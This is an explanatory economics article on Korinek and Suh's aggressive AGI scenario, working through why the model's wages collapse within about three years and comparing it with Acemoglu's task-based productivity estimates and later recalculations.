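# Korinek and Suh's aggressive AGI scenario: rapid wage collapse and the slow-adoption objection

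## What does the aggressive scenario assume, and how do its authors present it?

The aggressive AGI scenario is an economic simulation in which machines become able to do all human work within five years and wages collapse after about three.

The scenario comes from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), in which the economists Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Donghyun Suh studied how output and wages would behave if progress in AI led to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that can perform all tasks that humans can perform. "Collapse" here means that the wage falls to the return on a unit of capital (machines, computers and other produced equipment), rather than to zero, once labour is no longer scarce.

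### Tasks, complexity and the automation index

Korinek and Suh divide every job into atomistic tasks, small units of work that stay the same while the jobs built from them change. They rank these tasks by complexity, measured as the amount of computation a machine needs to perform them. A task that people find easy can therefore rank as highly complex.

The automation index, I, is the highest task complexity that machines can handle at a given time. Machines can do every task below it, and only people can do the rest. The index grows exponentially at a constant rate g, and nothing in the simulated economy affects this rate. This assumption reflects Moore's law, the historical pattern of computer chips doubling in efficiency about every two years. The automated share, Φ, is the fraction of all tasks below the index, so full automation means Φ = 1.

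How quickly Φ rises depends on how tasks are spread along the complexity scale, and above all on whether the scale has an end. Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine *Finance & Development*, described two views. The first is that human abilities have no upper limit. This fits experience since the Industrial Revolution, in which people automated simple tasks and moved into more complex ones, and it implies that they could keep doing so. The second view treats the brain as a computing device with biological limits, so there is a most complex task that humans can do. An index that keeps growing must eventually pass that task, which is when AGI arrives in the model.

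### The four scenarios

The paper has four scenarios. Their simulations share the same starting point and economic parameters but differ in the range of task complexity and the speed of automation.

| Scenario | Range of task complexity | Path of the automated share | Wages in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Unbounded | The share left to humans shrinks by 1 percent a year | Keep rising |
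| Baseline AGI | Bounded | Reaches 1 after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Bounded | Reaches 1 after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Part bounded, part unbounded | Rises fast, then slowly, and never reaches 1 | Collapse, then recover |

For the business-as-usual scenario, Korinek and Suh use a Pareto distribution, which has an infinitely long tail of ever more complex tasks. The share of tasks left to humans is 1 − Φ = I^(−λ), where a small λ means a thick tail. As the index I grows at rate g, this share shrinks at the rate λg, which they set at 0.01 a year.

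In the two AGI scenarios, the automated share of tasks is Φ = log I / log I_max, where I_max is the complexity of the hardest human task. The logarithm of the index I rises linearly over time, so the automated share does too. Korinek and Suh start every run at Φ = 0.608, having chosen this value and the initial capital stock so that labour would initially receive 66 percent of income. Machines can therefore already do about three fifths of all tasks at the start, and the aggressive scenario automates the other two fifths in five years. This is nearly 8 percentage points a year, compared with 2 in the baseline AGI scenario and about 0.4 in the first year of business as usual.

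The "bout of automation" scenario combines the two kinds of distribution. AI automates a large block of tasks in a short time, but a tail of tasks is never automated, for legal, cultural or other reasons.

In both AGI simulations, wages collapse before automation is complete. Full automation guarantees the collapse in this model but isn't required for it. Given the straight-line path, machines in the aggressive scenario can do about 84 percent of tasks at the three-year mark, so roughly one task in six still needs a person when wages collapse. People commonly summarise the paper as finding that wages collapse once automation is complete, which is an understandable misreading because the abstract first links the collapse to full automation and only then adds that declines may come sooner.

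The wording of the abstract varies between versions. A working paper circulated in 2023, and in 2024 Korinek and Suh issued the study in several series, including those of the Centre for Economic Policy Research and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). In the NBER abstract, lasting wage growth depends on automation proceeding slowly enough, while in another version it depends on a thick enough tail of complex tasks. In the model, both keep the rate λg low, the first through a small g and the second through a small λ. The EconPapers catalogue dates *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* to March 2024 and shows no revision. The four scenarios are the same despite the differences in wording.

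### Where the five years come from

The baseline AGI scenario assumes that AGI arrives in 20 years, and the aggressive scenario assumes 5. Both figures come from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who laid theoretical foundations for deep learning, the technique behind current AI. In May 2023 Hinton guessed that AGI might arrive in 5 to 20 years, though "without much confidence", as quoted in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek 2024). The paper simulates what would happen to output and wages if AGI arrived in five years, but doesn't estimate whether it will.

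The aggressive scenario also stretches Hinton's claim somewhat. He was talking about intelligence, while the scenario needs machines that can do every human task, including physical ones. In the same September 2024 paper, Korinek wrote that robots able to do any human task "will likely take longer than 5 years", though he expected AGI to help design them. Korinek (2025), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that April, put the lag between AGI and such robots at perhaps a year or two. The lag matters because so much work is partly physical. Korinek (2025), in a December workshop lecture with the same title, estimated that only 10 to 20 percent of the economy is purely cognitive. On his account, if AGI took five years, reaching Φ = 1 would probably take somewhat longer.

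### What the simulation leaves out

The assumption that matters most for the slow-adoption objection is that machines take over a task as soon as they are capable of it. No firm in the model has to notice the new capability, pay for it, reorganise around it or obtain permission to use it. (Where labour has already lost its scarcity, some people do work on tasks that machines could do, but only because labour then costs the same as capital.)

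Korinek and Suh also treat capital as uniform, so equipment used for one task can later serve a newly automated one. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic for AI, which runs on specialised computing hardware in short supply, and for organisational capital, meaning a firm's investment in working out new processes for a new technology. A separate extension of the model ties each unit of capital to the task it was built for.

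The model assumes markets without imperfections. Labour earns its competitive return and everyone who supplies labour is employed, so a fall in demand for workers lowers pay but never causes unemployment. The model also has no adjustment costs, so retraining a worker or refitting a factory takes no time or money. In their conclusion, Korinek and Suh name labour and capital adjustment costs as an interesting next step.

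Several other simplifications have less to do with adoption. In the main model, all workers are alike, the general level of technology stays constant, and neither land nor minerals limit production. Korinek and Suh relax these assumptions one at a time, and the added realism does not always improve the outlook for wages. Scarce minerals make it worse, whereas automated research can make wages grow again after a collapse.

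One extension of the model allows for slow adoption by adding a second curve, Ψ, for the share of tasks that society chooses to hand over to machines. Ψ can be no larger than Φ, the share that machines could do. The aggressive simulation has no gap between the two, so it includes neither jobs that people permanently reserve for humans nor tasks that pass to machines after a delay.

### How Korinek has presented the scenario since

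Korinek's best-known statement on likelihood is in the *Finance & Development* article of December 2023. He called himself "highly uncertain" and gave three of the four scenarios a probability greater than 10 percent each. The estimate did not cover the fourth, the bout of automation. He gave the same estimate for the same three scenarios in *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (Korinek 2024), the slides for an October 2024 lecture at the Joint Vienna Institute, a training centre for economic officials.

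A minimum of 10 percent for each of the three scenarios leaves most of the probability unassigned, so it is unclear from his statement whether he thought the aggressive case much less likely than business as usual. The minimum is still enough to support his advice that policymakers should test tax systems, safety nets and financial rules against each scenario.

It is less clear what the 10 percent refers to. Korinek introduced the three as "technological scenarios", which suggests a probability that the technology arrives. But he described the aggressive one as AGI within five years "with all the associated consequences for labor". Slow adoption by businesses counts against the estimate only if it includes falling wages on the same timetable, not just the arrival of the technology.

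Korinek was plainer about the charts of output and wages, which he presented as "an illustration of possibilities rather than as a precise prediction". He listed reasons why AGI might spread more slowly than the technology allows: organisational frictions, regulation, bottlenecks in chip supply, and society's choices about where to use it. Some jobs, such as priest, judge and lawmaker, might stay human indefinitely. In the December 2025 lecture, he showed another simulation from the paper, in which wages plummet once automation passes about 80 percent. He told the audience that it depended on specific parameter values and that he was showing it "just to show the possibility".

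Korinek raised the slow-adoption objection himself, and by September 2024 he had taken a position on it. He put "production and diffusion lags" first among the factors that would sustain demand for human labour after AGI, and accepted that people would for a time do work that machines could already do. He considered these lags temporary, along with machines' need to learn unwritten know-how, customers' distrust of machines, and legal protection of certain jobs. As machines become cheaper, he argued, keeping people in the same jobs becomes less and less economical, and fierce competition shortens the lags. He expected consultants and car workers to lose their jobs to machines sooner than government employees. His argument is about incentives, and he gave no estimate of how long the lags would last.

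Korinek's 2023 article lists technological benchmarks, investment in AI, adoption across the economy, and productivity and labour-market statistics as indicators to watch. His 2024 list of "harbingers" covers research breakthroughs, product releases, deployment and financial markets. Both lists include adoption, which is sensible because the aggressive scenario depends heavily on it, but neither gives a level of adoption that would confirm the scenario or rule it out.

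The fast scenario's timing has also changed. It put AGI five years away in December 2023, three to five years away in the October 2024 slides, and two to five years away in the April 2025 talk, which also changed the slower AGI scenario to 10 to 20 years. Counting from each statement, the earliest arrival moved from late 2028 to spring 2027, while the latest moved back to 2030. Korinek said in the April talk that the fast scenario was probably the closest to what the leading AI laboratories were predicting. But he also said that the full macroeconomic effects would take several years to show up in growth rates even after AGI. He gave two causes of delay, neither of which the simulation includes: the digital part of the economy starts small, and robotics would hold back the rest.

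Korinek is now on leave from Virginia and works at one of those laboratories, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He has joined its economic research team and heads its research on transformative AI, according to Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*. Some accounts wrongly say he runs all of the company's economic research. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) identifies Peter McCrory as chief economist. The aggressive scenario predates Korinek's job there by about two years. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) assign no probabilities to their newer scenarios and treat the spread of AI as a separate input.

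In April 2025 he also predicted, with little confidence, that AI agents, systems that carry out longer tasks on their own, would noticeably affect productivity and the labour market within 12 months, and that the productivity gain would appear in macroeconomic statistics. The gain did not appear. "From big macro perspectives, you can't really see AI anywhere yet," he told Cole in an interview that the University of Virginia published in September 2026. He explained this partly by the difficulty of measuring output in cognitive work, and partly by the fact that companies were still figuring out how best to use the tools.

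## Why do wages collapse after about three years in the model?

Wages collapse because machines become able to do new tasks faster than people build up capital. At first, there is a lot of capital for each automated task and little labour for each human one, so labour is scarce and well paid. As automation spreads, the same capital has to cover more tasks, while the same workers are left with fewer. After about three years, an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra unit of capital.

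### Scarce tasks and the wage

Korinek and Suh treat tasks as gross complements, which means they substitute poorly for one another. Doubling the work done on one task adds little to output if the others don't change, so when a task is scarce, it limits total output and its price is high. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. It is below 1 for gross complements, and the simulations set it at 0.5.

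In any task that machines can do, one unit of capital does the work of one unit of labour. While labour is the more expensive of the two, firms use capital wherever they can and keep people for the rest. Each automated task then gets K/Φ units of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1 − Φ) units of labour, where K is the capital stock and L the workforce. Output, Y, and the wage, w, are:

Y = A [K^((σ−1)/σ) Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) (1 − Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

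w = A^((σ−1)/σ) (Y/L)^(1/σ) (1 − Φ)^(1/σ)

Here A is total factor productivity, the output per combined unit of labour and capital. With σ = 0.5 and L = 1, the equations simplify to Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²] and w = [Y(1 − Φ)]² / A.

Automation raises Y, because firms can spread plentiful capital over more tasks, and this productivity effect pushes the wage up. Automation also shrinks 1 − Φ, and displaced workers move at once into the remaining tasks, so this displacement effect pushes the wage down. (In the 2026 model by Korinek and colleagues, displaced workers must search for jobs in other occupations.) If the capital stock stays the same, the productivity effect is stronger while few tasks are automated, so the wage rises at first. Once many tasks are automated, the displacement effect is stronger and the wage falls.

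Labour stops being scarce when a human task has as much labour as an automated task has capital. This happens when

Φ/(1 − Φ) = K/L.

After this point, the wage can't fall below the return on capital, because if it did, firms would hire people for automated tasks instead of buying machines. The wage and the return on capital both stay equal to A.

Stronger complementarity between tasks makes the collapse steeper, but it doesn't postpone it for a given amount of capital, because the elasticity σ does not appear in the condition. In Korinek and Suh's example, with ten units of capital per worker and σ = 0.2, the wage climbs until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then drops by about 85 percent.

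### The aggressive scenario in numbers

Korinek and Suh show the simulated wage path only as a chart, but their parameter values allow an approximate calculation by hand. They set A = 0.5, σ = 0.5 and L = 1, with a starting capital stock of K = 4.6 and a starting automated share of 0.608. The share left to people after t years is 0.392 × (1 − t/5). The figures in the table come from putting these values into the two equations, with capital held at 4.6, rather than from the paper.

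| Year | Automated share (Φ) | Output | Wage | Return on capital | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.608 | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.16 | 66% |
| 1 | 0.686 | 2.49 | 1.22 | 0.28 | 49% |
| 2 | 0.765 | 2.74 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 30% |
| 2.7 | 0.821 | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 18% |

At the start, each automated task has about 7.6 units of capital and each human task has about 2.6 units of labour. The two amounts become equal, at 5.6 units, after about 2.7 years, when the automated share of tasks, Φ, reaches 4.6/5.6, or 0.82. By then machines have taken over about 54 percent of the tasks that people did at the start. The wage has fallen by about 64 percent, although output is 31 percent higher.

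New capital delays the crossing slightly. The crossing would come at exactly three years if the capital stock grew 17 percent from its starting level, to about 5.4, which fits the paper's "about 3 years".

In this calculation, the wage falls from the first day. With 4.6 units of capital per worker, the wage peaks when the automated share is about 0.58, and the simulation starts just above that share. At first, each further percentage point of automation raises the wage by 4.4 percent through productivity and lowers it by 5.1 percent through displacement. After two years, the gain is 1.5 percent and the loss is 8.5 percent.

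Real economies may not have reached the peak yet. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) also derives a degree of automation that maximises wages, which depends only on the ratio of capital to labour, and it estimates that more automation would still raise average wages. The simulation's starting point affects whether wages rise before they fall, but it can't prevent the collapse if full automation arrives.

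### After the collapse

Once labour is no longer scarce, output is A(K + L). The wage stays at A = 0.5, while the economy grows in the long run at (A − ρ − δ)/η a year. Here ρ = 0.04 is the rate at which households discount the future, δ = 0.1 is the share of capital that wears out each year, and η = 2 measures how strongly households prefer steady consumption. Long-run growth is therefore (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2, or 18 percent a year. Labour's share of income is L/(K + L), which shrinks towards zero as capital doubles about every four years. The same parameters imply that households eventually save 56 percent of output to sustain this growth.

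The model has one representative household, which supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. Its total income rises throughout, so the wage collapse makes nobody poorer within the model. People who live mainly on wages would fare much worse than this household.

The 18 percent growth rate depends heavily on A = 0.5. Korinek and Suh call this value standard, but after the collapse A also becomes the return on capital. At 0.5, a machine produces half its cost in output every year, or 40 percent after wear. No economy has yet been in this position, so past growth offers little guide to the right value. Long-run growth would be 8 percent with A = 0.3, 3 percent with A = 0.2, and zero with A = 0.14.

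The size of the wage fall also depends on A, though less directly. Changing A alone scales the wage before and after the collapse by the same factor, so the wage still falls by 64 percent. But keeping labour's initial share of income at 66 percent with a different A requires different starting conditions. With A = 0.3 and the same initial return on capital, machines would start with 47 percent of tasks instead of 61. If the rest were automated over five years, the wage would collapse after little more than a year, but with capital fixed it would fall by only about a third.

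Another influential assumption is that one unit of capital replaces one worker. The economy starts with 4.6 units per worker, so replacing a worker takes less than a quarter of the existing capital per worker. If replacing a worker took more capital, the wage would settle at a higher level.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, lets this replacement cost vary. In his model, too, output eventually becomes a sum of what computing power and people contribute, and labour's share goes to zero. Wages settle at or below the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a worker, but average wages end up higher than before AGI. He studies the long run, so his result doesn't rule out a collapse before then, but it shows that a vanishing labour share is compatible with higher wages.

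Average pay can also hold up when workers are not all in the same position. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models an economy in which a job stays human as long as any of its core tasks needs a person. Near full automation, total labour income can shrink because fewer of these jobs remain, while average pay in them holds steady or rises. Wage statistics for people still in work could then miss much of the loss.

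### The race with capital accumulation

Capital accumulation works against the collapse, because more machines make the remaining human tasks scarcer by comparison, which raises the wage. In the aggressive scenario, though, the investment needed to keep the wage from falling soon becomes implausible. By Korinek and Suh's formula, with the capital stock at 4.6, the required investment, beyond replacing worn-out equipment, is 16 percent of output at the start, 44 percent after one year and 66 percent after two. In the 20-year scenario the starting figure is only 4 percent, which helps explain why wages there rise slightly before they collapse.

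Korinek and Suh's Proposition 5 limits how much saving can affect the wage. The lower limit is the wage path in the table, which assumes that nobody adds to the capital stock. The upper limit is the path if capital adjusts instantly, so that the return on capital never rises above ρ + δ, or 14 percent. This upper limit rises with each task that machines take over until automation is complete, when it immediately drops to A. The wage then equals A whatever people save. In the aggressive scenario, no pattern of saving could therefore make the wage collapse before 2.7 years or delay the collapse beyond year five.

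The upper limit corresponds to a well-known reason for optimism about wages. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) assumed competitive markets, constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output) and a constant interest rate. They proved that any improvement in technology must then raise the wage in an economy with one good and one type of worker. With many goods and types of worker, the average wage rises as long as investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods.

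In the simple case, the wage bill is whatever output remains after paying for capital (and for materials, which work the same way). Each extra unit of capital adds exactly as much to output as it costs, so additional investment does not reduce the wage bill. The entire gain from the new technology goes to labour, the only input whose supply is fixed.

With a constant interest rate, savers supply as much capital as firms want at an unchanged return. If the return rises instead, owners of existing capital receive part of the gain in output, and their income can rise by more than output does. In the table, output rises by 0.66 while the return on capital rises from 0.16 to 0.50. With 4.6 units of capital, the higher return adds 1.57 to capital income, so labour income falls by the difference, about 0.90.

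The economist Herbert Simon identified this exception in a 1965 book, which Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) credits as the source of the optimistic result. Simon argued that technology could lower real wages only by making capital scarce and pushing interest rates sharply upward. This happens in the first three years of the aggressive scenario. To keep the return on capital at 14 percent, the capital stock would have to grow from 4.6 to about 36 by year three. The wage would then be about 6.2 instead of 0.5.

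Before full automation, Caselli and Manning's result fails only because capital arrives too slowly. At full automation it fails for a more basic reason: machines can do everything that people do, so the gains no longer go to labour as the fixed input. Every unit of capital also yields A no matter how many units there are, so no amount of investment brings the return back down to 14 percent. Caselli and Manning acknowledged that if robots became identical to people, wages and all prices would fall to zero in the steady state, but they wrote that studying the path there would require a model of the transition. In Korinek and Suh's model of that transition, the wage stays at A because capital is finite at every date.

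In the bout-of-automation scenario, where humans always perform some tasks, capital can catch up. Labour becomes scarce again around year nine and wages start to grow.

Unlike Korinek and Suh, Edhan and Hellman make automation depend on investment, part of which comes from workers' savings. Rapid automation can then cut labour income so much that it reduces the funding for further automation. This is one reason the five-year path might slow down by itself, until capital and AI earn enough to pay for more automation without workers' savings.

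### Automated research and scarce minerals

The wage stays flat after the collapse only because A is constant. Korinek and Suh relax this assumption in an extension where machines also take over research tasks, so that A grows. Since the wage can't fall below A, it rises with technology even when labour has no scarcity value. In the numerical example, A would have to grow to 2.8 times its starting value to bring the wage back to 1.40.

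Research can also create a feedback loop in which more capital produces more technology, which produces more capital. Korinek and Suh show that output and wages grow to infinity in finite time once Γ/[(1 − Φ)(1 − θ)] exceeds 1, where Γ is the automated share of research tasks and θ measures how much existing knowledge helps to produce more. As production becomes fully automated, 1 − Φ goes to zero, so the condition is eventually met even if machines do only a modest share of research. In their simulation, this explosion comes shortly after year ten. Restrepo also models automated research but finds only steady growth, at a rate set by the growth of computing power.

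Fixed resources have the opposite effect. Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, and give it 10 percent of income. The condition for labour to lose its scarcity stays the same, but extra capital now yields less and less, so people eventually stop accumulating it. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, where the supply of complex human tasks is endless, wages peak after about 10 years and labour loses its scarcity after 25. The wage then declines towards ρ + δ, or 0.14, instead of staying at A, and growth ends. Caselli and Manning had similarly raised the possibility that if robots required some rare earth, its owners could collect the gains instead of workers.

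Korinek and Suh expect that in reality research will speed up growth and scarce resources will eventually limit it, but they did not build a model that combines the two forces. Trammell and Korinek (2023) survey the wider literature in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and leave open whether wages would rise or fall after full automation. They say the direction depends on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the kind of technology that people develop.

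## Do Acemoglu's task-based estimates contradict the scenario?

Daron Acemoglu's estimates contradict the aggressive scenario as a forecast, but they don't test its reasoning. Acemoglu, an MIT economist, expects AI to affect about 5 percent of work within ten years. Korinek and Suh ask what would happen to wages if machines could do all work within five years. The slow-adoption objection draws on Acemoglu's figures, but slow adoption explains only part of the difference between his estimates and the scenario.

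### How Acemoglu reaches 0.66 percent

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) divides production into tasks that either labour or capital can perform, much as Korinek and Suh do. He then applies Hulten's theorem, the rule that a small cost saving in one activity raises total factor productivity (TFP) by the saving times that activity's share of the economy. If an activity makes up 5 percent of the economy and its costs fall by 10 percent, TFP rises by 0.5 percent. To estimate AI's effect on TFP, he therefore needs the share of tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving on them.

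To estimate the share of tasks that AI will affect, Acemoglu starts with ratings by Eloundou and colleagues of which tasks generative AI and computer vision could affect. Weighting each occupation by its share of the US wage bill, he finds that 20 percent of labour tasks are exposed to AI. He multiplies this by an estimate from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision, that AI would be worth its cost in only 23 percent of exposed tasks, and gets 4.6 percent of all tasks.

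Acemoglu estimates a 27 percent saving in labour costs by averaging the results of two 2023 studies, one by Noy and Zhang on professional work with ChatGPT and one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-service staff with an AI assistant. Since labour is only part of the cost of a task, the overall saving is 14.4 percent. The TFP gain over ten years is then 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66 percent, which he presents as an upper limit.

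He also argues that this figure is probably too high, because the studies covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. He assumes that at most 73 percent of exposed tasks are of this kind and that AI saves only a quarter as much on the rest, though he calls these assumptions speculative. The average saving then falls to about 80 percent of its previous value (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25), and the TFP gain falls to 0.53 percent.

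Acemoglu estimates that GDP will rise by 0.9 to about 1.6 percent over the decade, somewhat more than TFP because firms also invest. He expects neither sizable wage rises nor substantial wage declines for the groups most affected, but he expects the gap between capital and labour income to widen.

Adoption costs enter this calculation only through the 23 percent, the share of exposed tasks in which AI would save more than it costs. The calculation includes no separate delay for firms to reorganise, retrain staff or obtain permission. If AI were worth its cost in every exposed task, the gain would be 0.20 × 0.144, or 2.9 percent over ten years. In the aggressive scenario, output rises by 31 percent in less than three years. Most of the gap therefore comes from how much work AI can do and how much it saves, rather than how readily firms adopt it.

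### What the estimate can refute

Acemoglu writes in a footnote to his introduction that Korinek and Suh predict a doubling of GDP over ten years in their baseline and consider a 300 percent increase in their aggressive case. He cites them to support his remark that some experts believe AGI "could be around the corner", and he contrasts these experts with "more grounded" forecasters. "Predict" is too strong, because Korinek presented the simulations as illustrations. Acemoglu does not dispute their model there, so anyone who uses his estimate against the scenario is applying it to a question he did not set out to answer.

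Acemoglu estimates that AI will affect 4.6 percent of tasks in the ten years from 2024. If he is right, AGI doesn't transform production in that period and the aggressive scenario doesn't happen. But his estimate can't show that the scenario's reasoning is wrong, because 4.6 percent of tasks is too few to meet the scenario's conditions for a wage collapse.

Acemoglu's estimate fits Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, in which machines take over nearly 10 percent of human tasks in a decade. That figure is about twice his, though it covers all automation rather than AI alone. The two models give similar results when automation is slow, and the disagreement is over how fast it will be.

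In The Irish Times' *Doubts creep in that generative AI can reverse stagnation of western productivity* (2024), Acemoglu said AI could make ageing economies more competitive once tools automate about 40 percent of a typical worker's tasks. The aggressive scenario passes that level after two years.

### Replies and recalculations

One reply to Acemoglu is that his estimate leaves out the channels that could matter most. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues this about AI's use in science. Acemoglu explicitly excludes scientific advances because he considers large-scale effects unlikely within ten years. He also excludes improvements in tasks that machines already perform. These exclusions are reasonable for a forecast about the AI of 2023, but they make the estimate a poor guide to AGI's effects.

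Another reply is that Acemoglu's inputs are out of date. The productivity studies date from 2023, and the 23 percent reflects the cost of computer vision at the time. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, objected that using this number for a whole decade amounts to assuming that AI will not get cheaper. They calculated that within ten years AI will be worth its cost in about half of exposed tasks if computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, and in about 80 percent if they fall by 50 percent a year. Acemoglu had partly anticipated this objection, reporting that allowing for cheaper processors would raise his TFP figure only to around 0.9 percent.

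Aghion and Bunel also replaced his other inputs, keeping the formula.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Exposed tasks where AI is worth its cost | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53% (implied) | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel's result is 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's. Across all the values they considered plausible, the gain runs from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. Their biggest change is tripling the share of exposed tasks to 60 percent, which is also their weakest step. The 60 percent comes from a study that rated human abilities rather than tasks and did not measure shares of GDP, so they had to assume that the exposed share of GDP was similar. Definitions of exposure also differ widely. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected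 Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which also uses Acemoglu's framework, counts a job as exposed only if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) gives a still higher figure, based on usage data. The company sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would take with and without its help. Claude estimated that the average task would take about 90 minutes unaided and that its help cut the time by about 80 percent. From this Anthropic projected an extra 1.8 percentage points of US labour productivity growth a year. The equivalent TFP gain is about 1.1 points, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth* says assumes a labour share of about 64 percent.

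That is roughly 17 times Acemoglu's annual gain. *AI Economics* (2026) puts both estimates into one formula and attributes the entire gap to the gain per task. The gain per task can't explain the whole gap, since a saving of 80 percent is only three times a saving of 27 percent. Anthropic's projection also assumes broad adoption, while Acemoglu counts fewer than a quarter of exposed tasks.

Anthropic's estimates of time savings are also less reliable than those from a controlled experiment, because Claude supplied them and people had chosen to bring these tasks to it. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the company later halved its projection after measuring how often Claude fails. Among API requests, Claude succeeded at about 60 percent of tasks shorter than an hour and 45 percent of those longer than five hours. The halved projection is still about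 eight times Acemoglu's, but none of these recalculations comes near the growth in the aggressive scenario.

A more technical reply is that Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes, because it keeps each activity's share of the economy at its starting value. When tasks are gross complements, Acemoglu's method therefore overstates large gains, since spending shifts away from the tasks that become cheaper. At the start of the aggressive scenario, giving a task to a machine cuts its cost by 89 percent, from a wage of 1.40 to a return on capital of 0.16. By year 2.7 the wage equals the return on capital, so the saving is zero. Extrapolating from the first day would give an output gain of about 47 percent by then, compared with 31 percent in the model.

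The theorem gives the total gain but not how workers and owners of capital divide it, and that division matters more for wages. In the aggressive scenario, the wage falls by 64 percent while output grows, so a productivity estimate, large or small, isn't enough to determine what happens to wages.

Acemoglu kept both of his TFP figures in the version published in *Economic Policy* in 2025. After his Nobel prize, he said in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* that nobody yet knew where new human tasks involving generative AI would come from. In 2026 he commented on a draft of the scenarios paper by Korinek and colleagues, who thank him and use his estimate as a benchmark, but this doesn't show that he accepts their scenarios.

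### Adoption as a separate number

The 2026 paper applies Acemoglu's accounting to a much wider range of assumptions, with adoption as an input of its own. Its approximate formula is:

TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × tasks affected × adoption share × gain per task

Here 0.6 is labour's share of income before AI. The adoption share is the fraction of the work AI could do that is actually done with AI. The gain per task is in logarithms, so 0.30 means productivity on a task rises by about 35 percent and 0.80 means it more than doubles. Korinek and colleagues start all three scenarios from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affects 14 percent of tasks and the adoption share is 10 percent. The table gives their assumptions and results for the start of 2030, with output and wages relative to a path without AI.

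| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption share | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task (log) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Part of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
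| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest case, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30, or 0.7 percent. This is close to Acemoglu's 0.66 percent, but it is reached by 2030 rather than after ten years. In the extreme case, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80, or about 14 percent, slightly above the exact solution of 13.4 percent.

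The extreme gain is 20 times the modest one because adoption is 3 times as high, the gain per task 2.7 times as large and the range of affected tasks 2.5 times as wide. With the modest adoption share, the extreme case would yield a TFP gain of about 5 percent instead of 14. Slow adoption makes a large difference, but capability matters at least as much. Since the formula multiplies tasks affected by the adoption share, productivity figures alone can't show which of the two is limiting AI's effect.

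Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults. The median respondent expected AI to handle six of eight listed cognitive tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40 percent of the work it could do. The answers imply a median GDP gain of 8.6 percent, close to the substantial case.

Even the extreme case does not produce a general wage collapse. AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 percent of workers. Demand for other workers grows with the economy, so their pay rises by a third. Total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so nearly all of the increase in GDP goes to owners of capital.

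The 11.5 percent fall in cognitive wages understates the harm to workers, because pay adjusts slowly in this model and firms lay people off instead of cutting pay further. Nearly 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed in 2030. When Korinek and colleagues let wages adjust freely, as Korinek and Suh do, cognitive pay falls by 42 percent and cognitive unemployment stays below 3 percent.

The rise in the average wage also depends on how quickly the economy can add capital. In the extreme case, the capital stock ends up 56 percent above its path without AI. At the model's ratio of capital to output, the extra capital is worth nearly two years of GDP, and almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their capital supply response is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They justify it by noting that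 computing capacity takes only a year or two to build and attracts finance from around the world. If the response were a third as large, the average wage would end up 9.2 percent below its path without AI instead of 9.7 percent above.

Korinek and colleagues do not allow for rapid progress in robotics, and largely for this reason they stop at 2030. They also leave out some of the feedback through which automated research could speed up automation. Since people still do the physical work throughout, their model can't represent AGI as Korinek and Suh define it. Their finding of no general wage collapse applies to partial automation over a few years and doesn't overturn the earlier result about full automation.

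### Comparing the amount of work automated

The three studies differ most in how much human work AI takes over, and how soon.

| Study | Share of human tasks | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | Ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme case | About 27% | By 2030 |
| Korinek and Suh, aggressive scenario | About 54% | Under three years |

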